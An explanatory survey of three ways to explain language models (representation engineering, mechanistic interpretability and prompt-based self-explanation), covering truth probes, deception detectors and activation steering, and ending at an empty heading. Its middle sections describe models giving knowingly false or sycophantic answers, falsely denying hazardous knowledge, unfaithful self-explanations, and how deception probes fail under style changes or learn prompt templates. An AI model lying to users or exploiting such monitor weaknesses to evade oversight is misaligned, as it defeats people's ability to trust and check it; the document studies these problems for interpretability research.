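# Representation engineering, mechanistic interpretability and self-explanation: three ways to explain a language model

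## What each of the three approaches examines

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the start of a document or conversation, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. Software picks one fragment, appends it and runs the network again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their answers this way. Researchers have three broad approaches to explaining a particular answer. In representation engineering, they look for patterns of internal activity that accompany high-level concepts such as truth. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to reconstruct the computation from small parts. In prompt-based explanation, they work only with text. They either ask the model for its reasons (a self-explanation) or prompt it many times and split its prediction into contributions of named factors (prediction decomposition).

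### Why known weights do not explain a model

People who have a model's files can see every weight, meaning every number that training adjusted, and could in principle recompute any answer by hand. But they lack a description of the model that a person can use. Nobody chose the weights with a purpose in mind. Training changed them in small steps to improve the model's predictions of text, and there is no record of what each one does. In Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?*, a 2024 survey of the field by Matthew Hutson, the computer scientist David Bau, a former Google software engineer, contrasts AI systems with ordinary programs. If a website drops in Google's rankings, he says, someone at Google will have a good idea why, but even the people who build current AI systems don't understand them that way.

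Language models are hard to understand partly because they are so large. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) traces their growth from the 340 million weights of BERT to the 175 billion of GPT-3 and the 405 billion of Llama 3.1. But a small network can be opaque too. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering source code from a compiled binary, where a programmer can read every instruction but still has to work out what the program does.

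### From text to probabilities

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads that move information between token positions. For example, they can move information about a name to the vector of a pronoun that refers to it. The second part, a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Its units are usually called the model's neurons.

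Both parts read the current vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, the "residual stream". Leaving aside some rescaling,

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{\ell} \left( a_\ell + m_\ell \right),$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $\ell$ add. From the final vector at the last position the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities.

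The numbers in these vectors at a given layer and position are activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations vary with the text. Because each layer adds its output to a shared sum, a researcher can add another vector partway through the model, and the later layers will process it with the rest. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect any single entry of the residual stream to mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of entries.

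### One false answer

An example from Scientific American shows how the approaches differ. In 2023 Sam Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, and his colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions. One asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the 18" is plausible. It is, because Rooney is a soccer player and "the 18" is the 18-yard box. The model answered correctly when it hadn't been given other questions first. After a series of questions for which the correct option was always A, it chose A again, which this time was "implausible". Why did it give this wrong answer?

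A representation engineer would begin with the concept of truth. They would run the model on many true and false statements, record the activations, find a direction along which the two groups differ, and see where the Rooney activations fall along it. The aim is to tell whether a false answer comes from ignorance or dishonesty. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call a model truthful if its assertions match the facts and honest if they match what it internally represents as true.

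Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. By the standard scoring, the largest LLaMA-2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9% of the time. Readings of a truthfulness direction, found with a procedure called linear artificial tomography, chose it 65.9% to 69.8% of the time. They conclude that the model often "knowingly" answers falsely, which is a stronger claim than the results support. A simple readout of the activations separates right from wrong answers better than the standard scoring does, but the rest of the network may not use that direction at all. And when the researchers prompted the same model to rate how truthful each answer was, accuracy rose to 59.2%, so prompting closed most of the gap without using the activations.

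A researcher using mechanistic interpretability would look for the parts of the network that computed "A". Obvious candidates would be attention heads that copy the pattern of earlier answers into the last position, and MLP layers that supply (or fail to supply) facts about soccer. The researcher would disable parts or swap their activations, see whether the answer changes, and try to diagram the parts involved and their connections. Nobody did this for the Rooney question, and it would take a great deal of work for a large model.

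The third approach, self-explanation, is to ask the model for its reasons. Here the model wrote, before giving its answer, that the phrase is not common in soccer and that "eighteen" probably refers to a yard line, as in American football or golf. It did not mention the run of A's.

### Where the approaches came from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his work on circuits, which began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying InceptionV1, an image classifier, the way early microscopists studied tissue. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They modeled these on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which,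 they note, was badly wrong.

Their best-supported example is a family of neurons that detect curves. Among other tests, they rotated an image and saw one neuron stop firing as the next began, and they set all the weights by hand according to the algorithm they believed they had found. The handmade version closely mimicked the original. Many other neurons are harder to explain this way because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates that small networks can do this, provided that few of the features are active at once. Much later work tries to overcome this obstacle, including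 work on sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to separate such features. Elhage and colleagues extended the circuits programme to transformers, but only to models with at most two layers and no MLPs, which they had made much less progress in understanding.

Zou and colleagues named representation engineering in 2023 and defined it partly by contrast with the study of circuits. They borrowed the contrast from neuroscience, where the "Sherringtonian" view explains cognition as the result of connections between individual neurons in circuits, while the "Hopfieldian" view explains it as the result of representational spaces, which populations of neurons implement through their joint activity. They meant representation engineering to apply the Hopfieldian view to AI.

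They also use two of the levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for analysing any information-processing system: the algorithmic level (which variables the system tracks and how it transforms them) and the implementational level (which physical parts carry out those transformations). In their scheme, representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability each cover both levels. A circuits researcher describes the algorithm as node-to-node connections and the implementation as neurons and pathways, while a representation engineer describes the algorithm as movement through representational spaces and the implementation as population activity.

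"Representation Engineering" argues for the second way mostly on the grounds that it is more useful. One could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, or a program from its assembly code, but would learn little that way. The paper also considers it unlikely that circuits can fully explain a network even in principle, citing experiments in which removing entire layers did surprisingly little damage. That evidence seems too weak for the claim, since a network with several overlapping circuits for the same job would also survive the removal of layers.

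Representation engineering and circuits research also overlap. Olah and colleagues had already defined a feature as a direction, a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, and treated single neurons as a convenient special case. Both approaches therefore look for directions, and they differ more in the order of work. A representation engineer names a concept first and then searches for it, while a circuits researcher starts with whatever the network contains, tries to interpret it and traces the weights from there. *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the two approaches as complementary, as do Zou and colleagues in their appendix.

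Prompt-based explanation grew out of free-text rationales, which explain a prediction in ordinary sentences. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an older design in which engineers train a separate component on example explanations to write the rationale, and cites 2019 work by Rajani and colleagues as one example. This training makes the rationales convincing but does not guarantee that they are accurate. Large language models made the separate component unnecessary. In chain-of-thought prompting, which a team at Google introduced in 2022, the user shows the model a worked example, and the model then writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

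### Direction of work and access

In the approach that Zou and colleagues call "top-down", the researcher starts from a behaviour-level concept, such as honesty, and looks for the internal activity that goes with it. Mechanistic interpretability is "bottom-up", since the researcher starts from neurons, features and weights and builds towards behaviour. Prompting is better described as "outside-in", because the researcher sees only the text that enters and leaves the model and infers the rest.

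These differences determine who can use each method. Tracing a circuit requires both weights and activations, which Zhao and colleagues call white-box access. Reading a concept requires activations for texts the researcher chooses, and steering a model also requires the ability to overwrite activations during a run. Prompting requires only text. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that many models offer only an inference API, which lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs. Prompting may therefore be the only method available to an academic or regulator who wants to examine a closed commercial model. Bau objects to companies' secrecy about their largest models for similar reasons, while OpenAI defends it on grounds of safety.

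### Faithfulness and plausibility

The explanation about American football would satisfy many readers who know little about soccer. It is plausible, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as convincing to people. It is not faithful, because it leaves out the earlier run of A's that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds.

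Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation can be faithful even if the model's answer is wrong, as long as the explanation accurately describes the reasoning behind that answer. They doubt that self-explanations are usually faithful, mainly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no separate information about how it made the prediction. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the concern that demand for user-friendly explanations pushes developers towards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

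People's ratings do not show whether an explanation fits the model's computation, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the computation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

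Since nobody can look up the true reasoning, every test of faithfulness leans on some assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature:

- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
- on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.

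Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of these holds for large language models, which can give different outputs for the same input and can change an answer because of a missing comma. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing measures may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and conclusions vary with the task and the model. It seems wise to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, because any explanation shorter than the computation itself leaves something out and will therefore fail on some input.

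Methods that examine the model's internals can also mislead. A direction labeled "truth" or a tidy circuit diagram can be just as plausible and unfaithful as a paragraph of text. Researchers once considered attention maps inherently interpretable, until several groups questioned whether the maps showed what the model relied on.

### Four tests

Zou and colleagues describe four kinds of experiment that can provide evidence for an internal explanation. Two of these have precedents in biology, one in lesion studies and the other in genetic rescue experiments.

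| Test | What the researcher does | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from the activity, on familiar and on new kinds of data | The activity accompanies the concept |
| Manipulation | Stimulates or suppresses the activity and compares the result with a baseline | The activity has a causal effect |
| Termination | Removes the activity and measures the loss of performance | The activity is necessary |
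| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only the identified activity | The activity is sufficient |

The tests can disagree, as Zou and colleagues show. They took pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant or beneficial than the other, and used five methods to find a direction for "utility" in a LLaMA-2 chat model with 13 billion weights. To test correlation, they measured how well each direction picked out the better scenario. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and let the model continue each one while they pushed its activations one way or the other along the direction. They then compared the continuations with a sentiment classifier, using sentiment as a rough stand-in for utility. To test termination, they removed the direction and measured the drop in accuracy.

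Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe with labels, found the direction that predicted best, but pushing along it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. A direction from the difference between the words "love" and "hate" predicted and steered well, yet removing it caused no noticeable loss. The difference between the average activations of the two groups did best overall, so choosing a direction by prediction accuracy alone would have been a mistake.

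Both successes and failures on these tests can be misleading. A probe can detect information in the activations that the network never uses. A large push can change the output through a mechanism that the network doesn't use in an ordinary run, and if features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, pushing along one direction also disturbs other features. If a termination test fails because removing the activity has no effect, the activity may be irrelevant, or the network may also hold the same information elsewhere.

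Recovery is the most demanding test, and Zou and colleagues did not run it in the utility experiment. Most of their paper rests on correlation and manipulation. Causal tracing, a method from Bau and his colleagues that Scientific American describes, comes close to a recovery test. They give a model the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and get "basketball". Then they replace the name with "blah blah blah", so the model no longer gives that answer, and copy activations from the first run into the second until "basketball" returns. The activations that bring it back are sufficient to produce the answer in that setting. They may not be the only ones that matter, since Peter Hase, a computer scientist at Anthropic, has shown that edits to layers outside those that causal tracing picks out can also change the response.

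A researcher with only text access can apply the same logic to the input. Bowman's team ran a manipulation test when they arranged for the earlier answers to be A. This test supports a causal claim about the prompt but doesn't locate any mechanism in the network. In erasure, the counterpart of termination, the researcher deletes the words that an explanation cites as decisive and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models sometimes keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been deleted. An unchanged answer counts against the explanation, but it doesn't show what the model relied on instead.

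## Reading concepts from activations

Correlation is the easiest of the four tests to run, and a direction that passes it can also serve as a lie detector that takes little compute. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the detector needs only one dot product per response. It might catch a lie that can't be detected from the text alone.

### Linear artificial tomography

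Linear artificial tomography (LAT), the standard procedure of Zou and colleagues, takes its name and general plan from brain imaging. The researcher first puts each text into a template that prompts the model to consider the concept. For truthfulness, the template begins with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". In the utility experiment, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gave the model the scenarios without the template.

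Next, the researcher runs the model and records the activation at one layer and one token. By default this is the last token, where the model is about to name the amount. The researcher can instead use the concept word. For utility, the word "happiness" worked well in the middle layers. To choose the layer, the researcher tries several on a few labeled examples. For behaviours such as lying, the template tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and the researcher records activations at every token of the response.

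The last step is to pair up the activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, scale the differences to a standard length and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. This first principal component is the reading vector $v$. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. A new text with activation $h$ then gets the score

$$s = h \cdot v.$$

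Suppose activations had only two entries, with truthful answers at (3,1) and false ones at (1,1), and each pair contained a truthful and a false answer in random order. Subtracting the second answer's activation from the first's would give (2,0) when the truthful answer came first and (−2,0) when it came second. These differences vary only along the first axis, so $v$ = (1,0), and truthful answers score 3 while false ones score 1.

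PCA needs the alternating signs because it begins by subtracting the average difference. If the truthful answer always came first, every difference would be (2,0), and so would the average. Subtracting it would leave only zeros, with no variance for a component to capture. So when Zou and colleagues know which prompt produced which activation, they flip the sign of every other difference. PCA also can't distinguish (1,0) from (−1,0), so they need a few labels to decide which end of the axis means "true".

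### Difference-in-means and linear probes

PCA finds whatever varies most, which may not be the concept. Suppose answer length also moves the activation by 5 along the second axis, whether or not the answer is true. The differences are now (2,5), (2,−5), (−2,5) and (−2,−5), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 25 along the second, so PCA returns (0,1), which measures length. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of their runs do much worse than average because the sample happens to contain a superficial difference like this.

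Labels solve this particular problem. In the difference-in-means method, the researcher subtracts the average activation of the false answers from the average activation of the truthful ones. Length cancels out, and the result is (2,0). A supervised linear probe, usually logistic regression, instead fits

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to predict the labels as well as possible. A probe can pick up differences that a simple average would blur. It also has more freedom to go wrong, because activations have thousands of entries, and with fewer examples than entries many directions fit the training data perfectly.

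Neither difference-in-means nor logistic regression is always better. Difference-in-means did best overall in Zou and colleagues' utility experiment. But *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression did best when the safety organisation Apollo Research compared several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. Both methods, like LAT, assume that the concept varies along a straight line. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much stronger evidence that some features are linear than that all are.

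### The TruthfulQA experiment

In their best-known use of LAT, from 2023, Zou and colleagues compared three ways to get answers from LLaMA-2-Chat on TruthfulQA. The first was standard scoring, which takes the answer choice to which the model assigns the highest probability. The second was to ask the model to rate each answer's truthfulness with one of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high". The third was LAT, with three alternative sets of stimuli: fifty questions from another benchmark, five examples that the 13B model wrote, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA.

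| Model | Standard scoring | Rating in words | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

LAT's average lead over the verbal ratings comes mostly from the 7B model, which can hardly rate answers in words. For the 13B model, the two methods are nearly tied.

Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because PCA itself uses no labels, but they used labels to choose the layer and the sign. For the first set of stimuli, they used 25 labeled questions to do this. The choice of layer can matter a lot. For the 13B model and the third set of stimuli, accuracy was 54.2% at the layer they chose in advance and 64.2% at the best layer.

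### Does the gap show dishonesty?

Zou and colleagues base their claim of dishonesty partly on a comparison of model sizes. Verbal ratings improve with size while standard scores don't, and they infer that larger models know more but are less honest about it. They define an honest model as one that asserts what it believes, so the inference requires evidence about what the model believed when it gave the false answer.

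The LAT template, unlike the standard scoring prompt, asks the model whether an answer is true, and the question may itself trigger the computation that LAT detects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) provides some evidence that the prompt matters. They trained truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B, once on bare statements and once on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. A reading under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the model's state under another.

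It also isn't clear which reading should count as the model's belief, because a user's suggestion can change the reading at one token but not at another. Zou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests a random answer. The 13B model's LAT accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 49.7% to 37.8% when they read the last token, but stayed at 50.6% when they read the middle piece of the word "truthfulness".

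A behavioural definition avoids some of this. Al Zami and colleagues, following the Liars' Bench benchmark, say that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and they take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. TruthfulQA applies no such pressure, so a model that prefers a popular misconception there may simply have learned it. Showing that the model lied would require finding that it usually gives the right answer when asked plainly. The 70B model's verbal ratings provide some evidence of this. The 7B model's ratings, at 32.2%, don't, so the direction is the only evidence that it is dishonest.

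Uncertainty is another possible explanation. Poulis and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kevin Liu and others, who found that where probes and outputs disagree, the probes are often better calibrated on uncertain answers.

### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

If a model has one general representation of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but scores the false statements higher.

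Early results were mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that difference-in-means probes transferred across some factual domains, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026). But other researchers found that probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" failed on statements containing "not". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, a general truth direction and a "polarity" direction that separates true from false affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones.

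Poulis and colleagues repeated this kind of test at every layer. Their probe, trained on affirmative statements about cities, was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained similar shares of the truth-related variance, and the polarity direction faded after that. The two-dimensional picture thus seems to describe one stage in the model's processing. Harder statements remained a problem at every layer. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country reached only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. These results all come from models with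 2 to 9 billion weights.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. They trained one probe for each of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, ethical, and truth within a work of fiction), and each probe transferred well to the other four kinds. The probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In that test, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer, and counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. AUROC was about as low on a set in which the user asks for dishonest statements, so that telling the truth counts as the lie.

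A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that no general direction exists, since a probe trained on one domain may just not find it. Ying and colleagues could also account for the failures geometrically. They compared the probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ of two domains with

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

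where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, so that dimensions in which the activations barely vary count for little. This similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

This is less useful for detecting an unfamiliar kind of lie, because the joint probe requires examples of each kind and the formula requires a probe already trained on the new domain. Further training can also change the representation that a probe has to detect. Probes trained on the non-ethical statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B model before chat training and 0.62 afterward.

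### What lie detectors detect

Probes for deception often look almost perfect on the data researchers built them for, but they can fail on other data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) gave 1,000 factual questions to Gemma 3 models of four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion weights, with standing instructions to answer either honestly or falsely. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size (guessing scores 0.5). On a different dataset, in which the model contradicts its own estimated belief, the 27B probe scored 0.147. When Kumar told the model to answer in the style of a pirate, the score was 0.544, and the average over eight such styles was 0.485.

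Kumar blames narrow training data and reports that a probe trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. But that probe also read a different layer, where a probe trained on none of the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four test styles. The change of layer therefore seems to account for most of the recovery.

The larger problem is that these probes may not detect lying itself. In 29% to 41% of the cases where Kumar told the models to lie, they gave the correct answer anyway, so they may not have lied. The probes scored these cases just like the real lies, so they had learned to recognise the instruction, or perhaps an intention to deceive, rather than false answers. *Rift* (2026) reports an even cleaner result with the same weakness. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, a probe trained on lies about history scored a perfect 1.000 on geography and science,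 but all three subjects shared a prompt template, and the paper concedes that the probe may have learned the template. Zou and colleagues' own honesty detector reacted to the words "too high that it would raise suspicion", where the model was openly discussing a lie it might tell.

Liars' Bench removes part of this confound, since it contains several kinds of lies that the tested models produced themselves. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on one dataset at a time, the average AUROC was 0.983 on the same dataset and 0.732 on the others. They did better with a form of difference-in-means, in which they had the model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This gave 0.916 without any labeled lies. The same method failed on Qwen2.5-72B, where it scored 0.453 and ordinary probes scored 0.559.

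A high score can be misleading, as in the hardest of their datasets, where the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. Nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge and few of the honest answers are, so anything related to the wording of a denial will rank most lies above most honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions for comparison, and the top 2.5% exceeded 0.926. A trained probe scored 0.936, only slightly above that cutoff. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the same probe caught none of the 139 lies.

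They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the role-play direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. To separate knowledge from wording, they built another direction from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.793. It also worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. This is probably the best-controlled evidence that activations can distinguish a false denial from an honest one. However, the lies and honest denials still answer different questions, and the direction may partly reflect that.

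### Information the model may not use

Better controls can rule out the possibility that a probe is only picking up wording or templates, but they can't show that the model relies on what the probe reads. Ying and colleagues tested whether it does by pushing activations along their truth directions. Directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The general direction, which separated true from false in every domain, made performance slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce its answers.

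## Steering models by changing their activations

Interventions like the one by Ying and colleagues give stronger evidence than readings. A probe compares different texts, and texts that differ in truth usually also differ in wording, topic or the instruction that produced them. A steering experiment keeps the text the same and changes only the activations, so any systematic change in the output must come from the intervention. If a supposed truth direction tracks the length of an answer, pushing along it should make answers longer or shorter, not truer. Zou and colleagues therefore put more trust in reading methods that also allow control.

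### Three operations

Let $R$ be the activation at one layer and token, $v$ a concept vector, and $R'$ the activation that the later layers receive instead of $R$. Zou and colleagues use three operations. The simplest is addition or subtraction:

$$R' = R \pm v.$$

The second depends on which side of zero the activation already lies, and amplifies it in that direction:

$$R' = R + \operatorname{sign}(R \cdot v)\, v.$$

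The third, projection, removes whatever part of the activation lies along $v$:

$$R' = R - \frac{R \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v.$$

In the earlier two-entry example, truthful answers were at (3,1), false ones were at (1,1), and the difference in means was $v$ = (2,0). Adding $v$ to the false answer's activation moves it to (3,1), where the truthful answers are. For projection, the false answer has $R \cdot v$ = 2 and $\|v\|^2$ = 4, so it moves to (1,1) − ½(2,0) = (0,1). The truthful answer also moves to (0,1), so the later layers receive the same activation for both.

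Addition thus gives a manipulation test and projection a termination test. But projection also set the first entry of both activations to 0, a value neither had before, so any drop in performance may be partly due to the unfamiliar activations. The sign-dependent operation pushes two groups apart only if their dot products with $v$ have opposite signs. It would not help here, because both dot products are positive and both activations would move the same way.

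Researchers multiply $v$ by a coefficient that sets how strongly it steers the model. In an experiment called concept injection, they also add a vector representing a concept to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

### Fixed vectors, contrast vectors and LoRRA

The choice of $v$ that takes the least compute is a reading vector from a procedure such as LAT. The researcher computes it once, and using it requires one vector addition per layer and token. Its weakness is that it pushes every input in the same direction.

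A contrast vector depends on the input. The researcher runs the same text with two opposing prompts, for instance one that calls for honesty and one for dishonesty, and takes the difference between the activations. Zou and colleagues found that this steers the model much more strongly than a reading vector. It also takes much more compute, because every new input requires the two prompted runs as well as the steered one. Steering one layer changes the input to later layers, so contrast vectors computed for those layers in advance may no longer fit. Zou and colleagues therefore steer the earliest chosen layer first, then compute the contrast vector for the next one, and repeat.

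Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves the cost from use to training. It relies on low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weight matrices. Instead of changing all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, for example, an engineer can add the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total. Zou and colleagues attached adapters to the attention weights only and kept the original model frozen. For each training text $x$, they trained the adapters to reduce

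$$\left\| R_{\text{adapted}}(x) - \left( R_{\text{original}}(x) + \alpha v_c + \beta v_r \right) \right\|,$$

where $v_c$ is the contrast vector for that text, $v_r$ is an optional reading vector, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their strengths. They summed this distance over the chosen layers and counted only token positions in the response. The adapted model thus learns to produce, from an ordinary prompt, the activations that steering would have given it. Engineers can then merge the adapters into the weights, and the model runs at its usual speed.

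In 2023 these methods gave the best published results on TruthfulQA. Zou and colleagues report a gain of 18.1 percentage points over the unsteered model's score, without using labels for honesty. They describe this as making the model more honest, but whether it did depends on what the model believed, as with their claim of dishonesty.

### Recursive feature machines

PCA and logistic regression are linear methods. The recursive feature machine (RFM) instead uses a nonlinear predictor to find a direction. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models. The RFM starts with labeled prompts, as few as 64 per concept, and their activations at one layer. It then alternates between two steps.

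The first step fits a predictor $f$ of the label using kernel ridge regression. The prediction for a new activation is a weighted sum over the training examples, in which similar examples count for more. The similarity between activations $x$ and $z$ is

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance and $M$ sets how much each direction contributes to that distance. At first, $M$ is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The second step asks which changes in the activation would change the prediction most, and updates $M$ accordingly:

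$$M \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

This matrix is called the average gradient outer product. The next round gives more weight to directions that affected the prediction. After a few rounds, the matrix's top eigenvector becomes the concept vector, because it is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive.

In the earlier example, PCA found the answer-length axis because the activations varied most along it. A predictor trained on truth labels does not depend on length, so its gradients have the form $(g, 0)$. $M$ then has a single nonzero entry, $g^2$, in the top left corner, and its top eigenvector is $(1, 0)$, the truth axis. Difference-in-means found that axis too, but the RFM should do better when the concept is not a linear function of the activations.

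How often that happens is less clear. Beaglehole and colleagues compared methods for detecting hallucinations in the HaluEval dataset, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. With information from all layers combined, RFMs were 93.8% accurate and logistic regression 93.5%. LAT reached only 77.3%, but logistic regression on a single layer reached 92.8%, so most of the improvement over LAT seems to come from using labels. On another dataset, FAVA, the nonlinear RFMs had a clearer lead over logistic regression, with 68.4% against 61.4%.

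To steer a model, researchers add a small multiple of each layer's concept vector to that layer's activations at every token. They can also add vectors for several concepts at once, such as dishonesty and Shakespearean English.

The group published a larger study, "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", in *Science* in February 2026. It covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and "topophiles" (people who love a particular place). According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers worked with open models such as Llama and DeepSeek but could not test closed models such as Claude. They needed fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor to find a concept and steer towards it. The method worked in Chinese and Hindi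 as well as English, and steering also improved the models' translation of Python code into C++. The researchers observed that newer and larger models were more steerable.

These results depend heavily on technical details such as which token the activations are read from. A follow-up by one of the same researchers, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), used the same 512 concepts and the same evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts ask for the model's thoughts on statements such as "Life is what you make of it", and half of them begin with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, which introduce the model's reply and include two markers that open and close the label naming the speaker. The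 *Science* study read its activations at the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried other tokens, and then a rule that picks, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the instruction. The table shows the share of concepts they could steer.

| Concept class | Closing marker | Opening marker | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Topophiles | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
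| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

Moving the reading point by two tokens made most of the fears steerable. After also changing the labels and the choice of layers, Davarmanesh and colleagues steered about 95% of all concepts. A failed attempt to steer is therefore very weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. Comparisons between models are also harder to interpret, because a token that suits one model may not suit another.

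### Persona vectors and character traits

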